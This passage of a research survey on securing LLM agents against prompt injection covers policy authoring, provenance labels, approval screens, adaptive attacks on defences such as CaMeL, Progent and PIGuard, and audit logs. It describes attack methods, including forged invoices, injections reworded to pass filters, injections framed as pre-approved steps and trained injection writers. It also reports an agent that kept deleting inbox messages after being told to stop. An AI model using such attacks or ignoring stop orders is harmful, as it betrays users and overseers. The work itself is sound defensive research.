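Mellafe Zuvic would let only the operator write policy. No rule may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the rule meant to check it. An attacker therefore can't manipulate the policy while the agent works. This approach suits a shop that pays a few known accounts, but somebody has to maintain the lists, and a developer can't know that a particular customer hired a new plumber last week.

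Users do know such things, but they may not turn them into firm rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. In seven of these, the agent exceeded the user's request without any attacker prompting it. One group approved each action, and another relied on a model's review. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

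People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Their rules reduced the number of questions from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. The three designs differed in several respects, so we can't tell from the study why people who had written rules approved more.

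A rule about consequences also depends on recognising them correctly. In a separate test on 100 deliberately difficult tools, a language model agreed with human judges about a tool's main action 90% of the time. If the model fails to recognise that a tool spends money, a "never" rule for spending won't block that tool.

A model can write rules for any request with almost no effort from the user. Conseca and Progent do this for each task, but a model that reads untrusted text while writing the rules can be manipulated. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the writing to before the agent starts work. A model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of successful attacks. A solver searches for cases in which the draft would violate a safety condition, and the model revises the draft until the solver finds none. An administrator then confirms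 the rules, which stay fixed while the agent works.

The table shows how different policies performed on AgentDyn, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 72.9 | 8.6 |
| By GPT-5.5, ten rounds, with human review | 60.0 | 51.1 | 0.7 |
| By DeepSeek-v4-pro, five rounds, no review | 53.3 | 42.9 | 0.7 |
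| By the most restrictive of three models, five rounds, no review | 28.3 | 23.2 | 0.4 |
| Written for AgentDojo instead | 10.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |

Hardly any attacks succeeded under any of the policies, so here a poor policy author makes the agent less useful but not less secure. The reviewed policy did best, but it also had a different author, more rounds of revision and more examples to learn from, so the table doesn't show how much the human review added. When three other models ran the agent, the reviewed policy lowered the task completion rate without attacks by at most 3.4 points. The last row suggests that a company's rules may not carry over to new tools and new kinds of work.

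Errors can also be of the more dangerous kind. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate 372 access rules from English into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. With a single prompt, Claude produced a correct policy for 15.3% of the rules. Their system first breaks each rule into parts, such as who may do what and under which condition, then compiles and tests the code and returns any errors to the model. It produced a correct policy for 50.3%.

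Most of the failures were easy to see, because no code came out at all. This happened with 295 rules under the single prompt and 166 under the full system. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy worry more about four kinds of mistake that compile without an error:

- The model leaves out a prohibition and relies on refusal by default, which stops working once another rule allows the action.
- It drops a condition such as "for their team".
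- It turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.
- It omits the default refusal, and some systems then permit whatever the rules don't mention.

The single prompt handled three of eight prohibitions correctly and the full system handled seven, but eight is a very small sample. "Correct" means only that the code passed automatic checks, including tests the system generated from its own interpretation of the rule. If that interpretation was wrong, the tests could repeat the mistake.

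ActGov's results are consistent with these four mistakes because the effect of an omission depends on what the policy's author left out. When the software refuses everything the policy doesn't list, omitting a permission blocks the plumber's payment, but omitting a condition, such as the 200-pound limit, allows the attacker's payment.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

A sound rule still fails if the data it checks is mislabeled. Suppose the policy accepts an account number only from the user, and the user pastes an attacker's number from an e-mail into the request. The software labels the number as the user's and makes the payment. The 2026 survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* notes that researchers generally treat the user's prompt as trusted.

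Narisetty and colleagues argue that every labelling scheme depends on whoever or whatever assigns the first label, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies this step well enough. They expect real deployments to fail there, because somebody has to decide which headers, passages of text and other agents to trust.

IntentCap doesn't let pasted documents fill fields that carry authority, such as a destination. This rule would also block the plumber's genuine bank details if the user pasted them. And the software first has to detect that the user pasted the text, which seems much harder for an eight-digit number than for a whole document.

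Some sources look internal but accept text from outsiders. Dongol's security proofs assume that attackers can't write to any trusted source, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers can't count as trusted. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attackers can also forge information about a text's origin, and that a confirmation prompt didn't prevent the resulting harm.

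*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) proposes that website owners mark the parts of their pages they can't vouch for, such as customer reviews. Owners usually know which parts show other people's text. But the marks help only on sites whose owners are honest and add them, so the browser or the user would have to keep a list of trusted sites and use weaker defences elsewhere.

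ActGov uses a language model for part of the labelling, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The model must answer from a fixed set of values, and ordinary code makes the final decision. If the model mislabels an attacker's account number, however, the code can apply the correct rule and still make the wrong decision.

### Rules that never reach the decision

Some rules exist only as text in the model's context. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A model can fail to follow a rule that is in its context, and the rule may also drop out of the context before the model acts.

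*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies how rules from the start of a task can change when the software cuts or condenses a history that has grown too long. A rule can disappear, lose a condition or become attached to the wrong object. For example, an instruction not to delete a release's files until a certain check succeeds might become advice to clean up files when appropriate. Long tool outputs can cause this without an attacker, but an attacker could make it more likely by sending more text.

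Santos-Grueiro measured this pressure as

ρ = (tokens of task material) / (tokens of space available for it)

and replayed recorded histories from two agent toolkits, AutoGen and OpenHands, at different values of ρ. Rules in a protected part of the input survived throughout. With one of AutoGen's methods for limiting the history, rules stored as ordinary messages disappeared once ρ reached 0.75. The original recordings never went above 0.113, so these agents wouldn't have lost any rules at their actual workloads. In a further 90 trials, no model proposed an unsafe action even where rules were missing or damaged. The study therefore establishes how a rule can get lost, but not how often this leads to harm.

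A simple remedy is for the software to copy the rules in force into the model's input word for word before each decision, after checking that the complete set fits. In 48 trials with too many rules for the available space, the agent continued with an incomplete set in 25 when the software copied the rules without checking. With the check, the software stopped in all 25. Santos-Grueiro also describes a more elaborate design, but doesn't claim that it works better.

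A policy check outside the model avoids the problem for rules that code can express, such as a payment limit, but an instruction like "be polite to a plumber" has to stay in the model's context because code can't express it.

### What people see when they approve

When the rules don't settle a case, most designs ask the user, whose answer depends partly on what the question shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, because the violation lies in how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

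The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Twenty people used each version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
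| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence screen showed the user's original words next to a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging that information is uncertain, with an adjusted estimate of 7.9 points and a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on several linked steps, the last two screens did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

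If the prompt for the plumber's invoice is only "Pay 180 pounds?", the user can't see that the account number came from an e-mail and differs from the one they paid last time. A better prompt would show the account number and include both of these facts.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They probably do worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare and approval prompts are frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had told the agent to stop asking, often because a session could involve hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Engineering Reliable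 Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with prompts that only ask whether the agent may "continue".

Repeated approval is also weak evidence of what the user wants. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, users may approve out of habit or fatigue, so an agent shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking. The study suggests showing in the approval prompt whether the user could undo the action.

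Asking a reviewer more often can even reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of a reviewer whose attention declines with every question, not on tests with people. Suppose 10 of an agent's 500 daily actions are harmful. If the software refers the 50 riskiest to a reviewer, including eight of the harmful ones, a fresh reviewer might catch seven. If it refers all 500, a reviewer who has begun approving them without reading carefully might catch three.

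Companies have started to limit how often their agents ask for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft would refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person. OpenAI's Operator agent asks before taking actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and declines some high-risk tasks. Whoever sorts actions into these tiers is also writing policy, and an attacker who gets a payment classed as routine avoids the approval request.

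A company can test whether its reviewers still pay attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer misses. It also advises against using reviewers who benefit when the work is approved, and against rewarding reviewers for volume.

### Policies that people can correct

Defenders of external policies accept that people and models will write bad ones, but argue that anyone with access to an explicit policy can read, test and correct it, whereas nobody can find the line in a model that makes it accept an invoice. In one small example, an early version of ScopeGate let an amount recorded as "not a number" pass the comparison with the payment ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic's tests exposed the mistake, and a stricter comparison now rejects such an amount in every call.

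ActGov's solver does this more systematically. For a safety condition *A*, such as "no payment goes to an unconfirmed account from an e-mail", it looks for a situation *r* and a decision *v* that satisfy

*r* ∈ *R* and *P*(*r*, *v*) and not *A*(*r*, *v*)

where *R* is the set of situations the system can describe and *P*(*r*, *v*) means that the policy gives decision *v* in situation *r*. Any solution is a concrete example of a gap, which the author can fix before the agent runs. If there is none, the policy satisfies the condition in every situation in *R*.

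This is a good reply to the objection that separation only moves the problem, because moving it makes it easier to work on. But the solver checks only the conditions somebody thought to state, and *R* contains only the facts the system records. A dropped phrase like "for their team" may go unnoticed until somebody compares the code with the original sentence. A company with an administrator and a stable set of tools can do this work once and use the result for thousands of tasks, but a person who wants one bill paid is unlikely to read a policy that a model wrote a second earlier.

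## Do the security gains survive attackers who know the defence?

Most of the evidence for CaMeL, Progent and similar designs comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark whose attacks are older than the designs and so were not written to defeat them. An attacker can read the published description of a defence, try different messages against it and keep the ones that work. A policy that blocks every attack in the benchmark can therefore still fail against someone who has studied it.

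### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

AgentDojo's standard attack is a hand-written message that claims to come from the user and tells the assistant to do something else first. Only the attacker's goal changes between cases, so a filter that removes messages in this style stops all of them, even if it would miss the same demand in different words.

Suppose *s*(*x*) is the share of cases in which an agent carries out the attacker's goal after reading the text *x*. A benchmark with a fixed set *B* of texts measures the average of *s* over *B*. An attacker who can choose from a larger set *X*, which includes *B*, gets the best result in *X*:

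max *s*(*x*) over *X* ≥ average *s*(*x*) over *B*

The benchmark doesn't show how large the difference is, because nobody has run the other texts in *X*. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector called Attention Tracker, which scored perfectly on standard benchmarks by one common measure. But it missed 69% of the attacks in another collection, and a trivial change to the text made it miss all of them.

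*AutoDojo* recounts that many defences for image classifiers resisted fixed attacks but broke in 2018, when researchers adapted the attacks to them. In 2020, another group broke thirteen defences whose developers had already run their own adaptive tests. A developer's own adaptive test is therefore stronger evidence than a fixed benchmark, but still weak.

### Twelve defences that failed

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they attacked twelve existing defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the twelve had originally shown attack success rates near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The rate was above 95% for spotlighting and for prompts that repeat the user's request around the outside text, and 96% for Meta SecAlign, the model trained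 to resist injections. Human attackers reached 100%.

Attacks on Meta SecAlign had succeeded only 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure the effect of adapting attacks to the defence, but differences in set-up seem unlikely to explain most of a fiftyfold increase.

*AutoDojo* notes that the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study knew each defence completely, had ample computing power and drew on human experts. The results show that such attackers can break these defences, but they don't show that an ordinary criminal would. All twelve defences work by prompting the model, training it or filtering what it reads. None of them limits the agent's actions from outside, so the results don't carry over directly to CaMeL or Progent, which do.

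A defence can appear secure because it has been tested only against weak attacks. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write injections by rewarding it for each success. Against the smaller version of Meta SecAlign, the model barely improved under a standard training method, because nearly every attempt failed and gave it little to learn from. It improved steadily under a method that made more use of the rare successes. Yin and colleagues tested eight defences, mostly on reading and question-answering tasks, and conclude that current defences can't both stay highly useful and resist a trained attacker.

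### Adaptive attacks on separated designs

Attackers have to disguise their text to get past a filter, but to get past a policy check they need an action that the policy allows and that harms the user, whatever wording they use. Getting past the policy check seems harder, and *AutoDojo* tests whether it is.

Its attacker can place text in something the agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review, and can count how often the text works, but can't see the agent, its defence or the user's request. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the earlier attempts and their scores to write a new text, six times for each goal. Each text's score is the number of different user requests it hijacks, because someone who plants a single text can't tailor it to every user.

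The researchers ran this search against ten defences on five models, using 389 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking, chat and travel suites. The table gives some of the GPT-4o-mini results as percentages. PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. ROPE blocks a tool call when a sensitive argument comes from untrusted data instead of the user.

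| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Spotlighting | 59.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

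Under the fixed attack alone, PIGuard looks as secure as CaMeL. The adaptive figure is sometimes lower than the fixed one because the search had to produce a new text, even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text succeeded more often, so the higher figure is the better estimate.

One successful attack on PIGuard closely resembles the plumber's forged invoice. The user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file. In the fixed attack, the file contains an order to the assistant, and PIGuard deletes most of it. The adaptive search produced an ordinary-looking bill that listed the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard found no instruction to remove, so the agent paid the attacker and told the user it had paid the bill.

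Rewording of this kind doesn't help against CaMeL or ROPE, which both track information flow. They check where the account number came from, and changing the surrounding words doesn't change that it came from the file. The policy still has to be right, because if its author forgets to mark the payee as sensitive, even a plainly worded attack can succeed. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE stopped every banking attack, but 11.4% of the adaptive attacks on chat tasks succeeded. ROPE shares four authors with *AutoDojo*, so its results need an outside check.

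DRIFT uses a language model during the task to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's request, so an attacker can try to persuade that model. The adaptive attack at least doubled the success rate against DRIFT on all five models, although the highest rate was only 9.0%. Against Progent, the rate changed by between −0.5 and +2.1 percentage points. These figures probably understate Progent's vulnerability a little, because the researchers saved money by developing the attacks against a version in which a cheaper model wrote the policies, then ran the final tests with GPT-4o writing them. They acknowledge that an attacker who developed attacks against the GPT-4o version could do better.

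CaMeL let through at most 1.8% of attacks on any model, but it completed only 39% to 68% as many tasks as the undefended agent, depending on the model. Some of that security may come from failing at tasks. All of CaMeL's security failures were in the travel suite, where it completed 10% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and no attack succeeded, while with GPT-5.4-mini it completed 70% and seven of 140 attacks succeeded. That suite includes the hotel-promotion attack, so these seven may involve misleading text rather than a harmful action.

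The choice of model mattered as much as the defence. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 1.8% of cases. Adding CaMeL reduced successful attacks from seven to two, or 0.5% of cases, but also reduced task completion to 40.4%. These figures favour using Haiku without CaMeL, but they may understate the risk, given that Meta SecAlign's attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 96%.

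The filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside data, as in "do all the tasks on my TODO list". With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the action and its details. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attack's success rate was at most 11% for every kind of request, except that it reached 20.8% against Progent with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Only 24 of the 389 cases leave the action open, so the rates for those cases are rough.

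On AgentDyn, whose tasks need replanning, blocking more didn't always improve security. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed only 6.7% of tasks, yet 15.2% of the fixed attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 43.3% of tasks, close to the undefended agent's 46.7%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.9% of the time.

These tests involve an attacker who adapts to a defence without knowing what it is. When the researchers told the search model why its texts had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores, the attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search optimised for getting past the filter and produced texts that the agent was less likely to follow. A more skilful attacker could presumably make better use of the same information. Someone who knew that the target was CaMeL could stop rewording texts and look for a useful branch in the plan or a side channel, neither of which this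 search was designed to find.

### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues designed an attack for one separated system, Progent, which they chose because its code is public. The attack targets the part that an attacker can send text to, the language model that writes and widens the policy. The injection presents the harmful action as a routine, already approved step, in the hope that the policy model will permit it. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy model.

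The evaluation used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each task with every injection in its suite, and ran each pair three times. The table gives average percentages.

| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
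| Chat | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

Progent cut the success rate of the standard attack about sixfold, and the adaptive attack did no better. The researchers suspect that the milder wording meant for the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate is partly due to the attack being weak. *AutoDojo* also reports weak adaptive attacks. Against DataFilter, the best of four earlier ones succeeded 5.7% of the time with the same small budget, less often than the fixed attack.

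The office suite can't show whether the defence helps, because no attack worked there even without one. In a typical run, the agent read an injection in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question about appointments. The banking suite gives the clearest evidence for Progent, since attacks succeeded a tenth as often with it as without it, and the agent completed as many tasks. In the chat suite, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with Progent as without it, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent did less.

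Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because it uses a model to write the policy and update it after tool calls. Much of the lost usefulness may come from having a small model write the rules. In the *AutoDojo* tests, where GPT-4o wrote the rules, Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's usefulness on AgentDojo without attacks by only 3.5 points.

The three runs gave nearly identical results, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for Progent under the standard attack. This shows that the same attack keeps producing the same result, but doesn't show how a different attack would do. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study, which covers one weak model and one hand-written attack and hasn't been peer reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same principle as Progent. Their rates are close to the 0.5% to 4.2% that they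 say Progent's developers found with adaptive attacks on GPT-4o.

### Controls on shell commands

The results least favourable to separation come from software work. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 40 tasks and 56 planted attacks, such as leaking a secret key or disabling a safety check. The paper's agent issues one shell command at a time for everything from reading a file to contacting a website.

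Two separated designs were adapted to this agent. The Progent-style control breaks each command into the programs it runs and the places where it sends or writes data, and blocks anything that isn't on a list derived from the user's task. The CaMeL-style control writes a data-flow policy from the user's request alone and applies it to the same kinds of destination. Each was tested on 200 combinations of task and attack per model. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

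| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style | Progent-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 |

Neither control produced a reduction distinguishable from chance. The only clear change was the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent-style control. That model's low starting figure may be misleading, because a spending limit cut its runs short in the main benchmark. By contrast, attack success was lower for Meta SecAlign than for the Llama models it is based on: 11.5% versus 25.8% at 8 billion parameters, and 7.8% versus 29.6% at 70 billion.

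The CaMeL-style control leaves out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. One model still reads the outside text and chooses every command, so the agent has no control-flow integrity for an attack to break. The full Progent relies on typed arguments, but a shell command offers much less to check. A command to run a project's tests looks the same whether the test file is harmless or an attacker has edited it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to their own adaptations.

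How the researchers counted successful attacks probably matters too. A language model read the record of each run and judged the agent compromised if it treated the injected instructions as part of its task, even partially. By that rule, an attack may count as successful even when the agent tries to leak a key and the control stops it. The Progent-style control did block a great deal, since it cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured this. Across all their runs, 39% of those judged compromised showed no concrete trace of the attacker's goal, such as a changed file.

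Measuring what an agent attempts suits a hardened model, which changes those attempts, but it understates the benefit of an outside control, which acts only after an attempt. Attempts matter because an agent that keeps trying may find a gap, but a user whose key never left the machine has not lost anything yet.

The attacks were also fixed templates. In the main comparison of defences, the best one was a prompt to follow only the original request, with a reminder after every command. This cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues have already beaten the model-level defences that did well here, getting past similar prompts more than 95% of the time and past Meta SecAlign about as often.

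### Why the results differ

| Test | What the defence checked | Who wrote the rules | Attack | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in *AutoDojo* | Planned calls and the origin of their values | CaMeL's developers | Adaptive, without knowing the defence | The agent achieved the attacker's goal |
| Progent in *AutoDojo* | Tool calls and their arguments | GPT-4o | Adaptive, without knowing the defence | The agent achieved the attacker's goal |
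| Progent, by Narisetty and colleagues | Tool calls and their arguments | Qwen2.5-7B | One text, written for Progent | The agent achieved the attacker's goal |
| Shell controls, by Nguyen and colleagues | Shell commands | Derived from the user's task | Fixed | The agent adopted the attacker's goal |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Attack success on AgentDojo stayed low where the whole design was in place, the tools had structured arguments and the researchers counted completed actions. CaMeL did best, but its developers had written its policies specifically for these suites. Progent still stopped most attacks when a weak model wrote its policy, and the main loss was in useful work. Where one tool could do anything, the adapted controls had little information to base decisions on, and any attacks they did stop may not have shown up in the measure used.

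This is reasonable evidence that an outside check holds up better than a filter when the attacker rewords his text, but much weaker evidence about how the check handles an attacker who uses only the actions it permits. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing such an attack next.

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an attack. The user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker adds a note to the bill asking for the same amount to be paid again to another account as a service charge. A defence called ToolFilter works out from the user's request which tools the agent needs. These include the payment tool, so ToolFilter lets the second payment through. A check on the account number could stop this attack, but not one that sends money to the wrong approved payee.

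Weng and colleagues built 320 test cases in which the agent needs outside data to decide what to do and the injection fits that data. Their defence, ARGUS, traces each action back through what the agent has read and allows it only if the harmless parts justify it. They report that ARGUS cut attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, and that the agent completed 87.5% of tasks when there was no attack. They also report that it withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the system, but they ran that adaptive test themselves, as did the developers of the thirteen image defences.

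### What a decisive test needs

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and can optimise text against the deployed check, forge the apparent source of a value, try to persuade the user to approve an action, or probe for side channels. The evaluators would record attack success, how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user, and how much overhead the checking adds.

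The test should run the complete system, with its interpreter and policies, on tasks where the agent has to act on outside data. Some of the attacker's goals should be achievable with only the calls that the user's task requires, since a fixed plan can't rule those out. Evaluators should count attempted, blocked and completed actions separately, which would settle the doubt about the shell controls. They should also report results for the tasks the agent can finish, so that a broken agent isn't mistaken for a secure one.

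A failed attack is weak evidence for a defence unless the same attacker can succeed when the defence is off. Evaluators could run the attack with the system's argument check off, then on. A fall in success from 60% to 1% can be attributed to the check, but if the attack succeeded only 3% of the time without it, the attack was too weak to test the check. The software around the agent has to stay the same in both runs, because it can also affect whether an attack succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked on their simple agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same model, only 22.4% worked again.

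Some security claims need evidence other than attack tests. Engineers can establish control-flow integrity, for example, by inspecting the interpreter or proving it correct. Attack tests are most useful for what the proof doesn't cover, such as the policy, the labels and the user's approvals.

Five of the researchers who broke the twelve defences with Nasr also helped to build CaMeL. They know its weaknesses as well as anyone and disclosed some of them, but a failure to break it would be more convincing from a team that didn't help design it.

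## Does separation make an agent auditable?

Even a well-defended agent will sometimes pay the wrong account, and someone then has to find out why. An agent is auditable if its records let an outsider determine, for any action, who authorised it, which data shaped its arguments, which version of the policy allowed it, and whether the record is complete.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) uses a similar definition and adds that the record must cover the events around an action. Suppose a log shows that an agent read customer records and sent an e-mail, but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor then can't tell whether the agent sent a normal e-mail or got around the policy.

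If a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant log entry, Nian and colleagues call the result of checking that rule undecidable. For example, an auditor can't tell from a log without approvals whether the agent obeyed the rule "ask the user before paying a new account", however many tool calls the log contains.

### The forged invoice in two agents

Suppose an agent has paid the forged plumber's invoice, sending 180 pounds to the attacker's account. The table compares what an investigator could learn from a single agent and from one with a separate planner, quarantined model and policy check.

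| Question | Single agent that logs prompts and tool calls | Separated agent that logs each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the payment? | The user asked for a payment, but nothing ties the request to this account | The user's request produced the payment step, and the log shows any approval of the account |
| Which data shaped its arguments? | Possibly anything in the context | The invoice, and the e-mails the quarantined model read to find it |
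| Which policy version allowed it? | None, if the rules were only text in the prompt | The version the code applied |
| Is the record complete? | Depends on the logging software | Depends on the logging software |

Separation helps most with the second question. CaMeL's interpreter keeps a graph of how each value depends on others, so it can trace the account number back to the invoice. With a single agent, an investigator could search the log for the number and find it in the e-mail. This search works for a value the model copied, but not for one it worked out from several sources or for the model's decision to pay.

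The separated agent has this information while it runs, but a developer still has to save it.

### A decision record

Before making the payment, the orchestrator could write a record like this one:

```
record      47, follows record 46 (hash 9c1e40...)
time        5 October 2026, 09:14:22
action      make_payment(account = 40718826, amount = 180)
request     the customer, message 1
account     from the attachment to e-mail 883, via the quarantined model; untrusted
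amount      from the attachment to e-mail 883, via the quarantined model; untrusted
also read   e-mails 871 and 883, to choose the invoice
policy      payments, version 7, rule 4: ask if the account isn't approved
approval    number 12, the customer, for this account and amount; first use
decision    allow
```

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a format that includes most of these fields. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the previous record. If someone alters record 46, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 47. Someone who can rewrite the entire log could recompute every hash, so an outsider should hold either a copy of the latest hash or the key for signing the records.

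The approval has a number and a count because an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash may use the same approval twice. The record identifies e-mails by number so that the log doesn't become a second copy of the mailbox. Shah and Kathrotia would keep any full text an auditor needs in a separate store with restricted access.

Their format doesn't include the version of the policy that decided the call, so the sample adds it. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL that checks programs before they run, already gives each rule an identifier, an author and a date.

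### Inspection before the agent acts

A decision record helps only after the agent has decided. When a planner writes a complete program in advance, a reviewer can also check what the agent might do before it acts. CaMeLoT checks the whole program against rules that Nikolaou and colleagues write in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at different points in a run. The table gives examples, mostly from an agent that handles security alerts for a company.

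| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a value | A new password comes from a trusted source | AG(update_password ⇒ password_trusted) |
| Order | The agent requests approval before it disconnects a computer | AG(isolate_host ⇒ approval_requested) |
| Eventual outcome | The agent resolves or escalates every ticket it opens | AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) |
| Next step | The agent doesn't disconnect a computer straight after scanning attachments | AG(scan ⇒ AX ¬isolate_host) |

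AG again means "always, on every path". AF replaces "always" with "eventually", and AX replaces it with "at the next step".

A rule about order could require the agent to ask the user about an account before paying it:

AG(make_payment ⇒ confirm_account_called)

The invoice program from earlier has six lines and no confirmation step. CaMeLoT turns each line into a state and adds a start state and an end state, for eight in total. For each state, it records the tool being called and the tools already called. A model checker, software that explores every state the program can reach, then tests whether the program follows the rule.

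The rule holds for the first five lines because none of them makes a payment. On the sixth, the program calls `make_payment` while `confirm_account_called` is still false. CaMeLoT reports this path to the planner, which inserts `confirm_account(account)` before the payment. CaMeLoT then checks the new program and finds that the rule holds.

CaMeLoT checks every branch of a program. It treats a loop as able to stop or continue after each iteration, so the result covers any number of iterations. It ignores the conditions that select a branch, so it can reject a safe program because of a path that could never occur.

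The check also has no access to the values. In this example, it establishes that the program calls the confirmation tool before paying, but not that the user says yes or that the program pays the account the user confirmed. The confirmation tool has to stop the program if the user refuses, and CaMeL still has to check the payment at run time.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can currently read a shared file. They ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the remaining 75 tasks.

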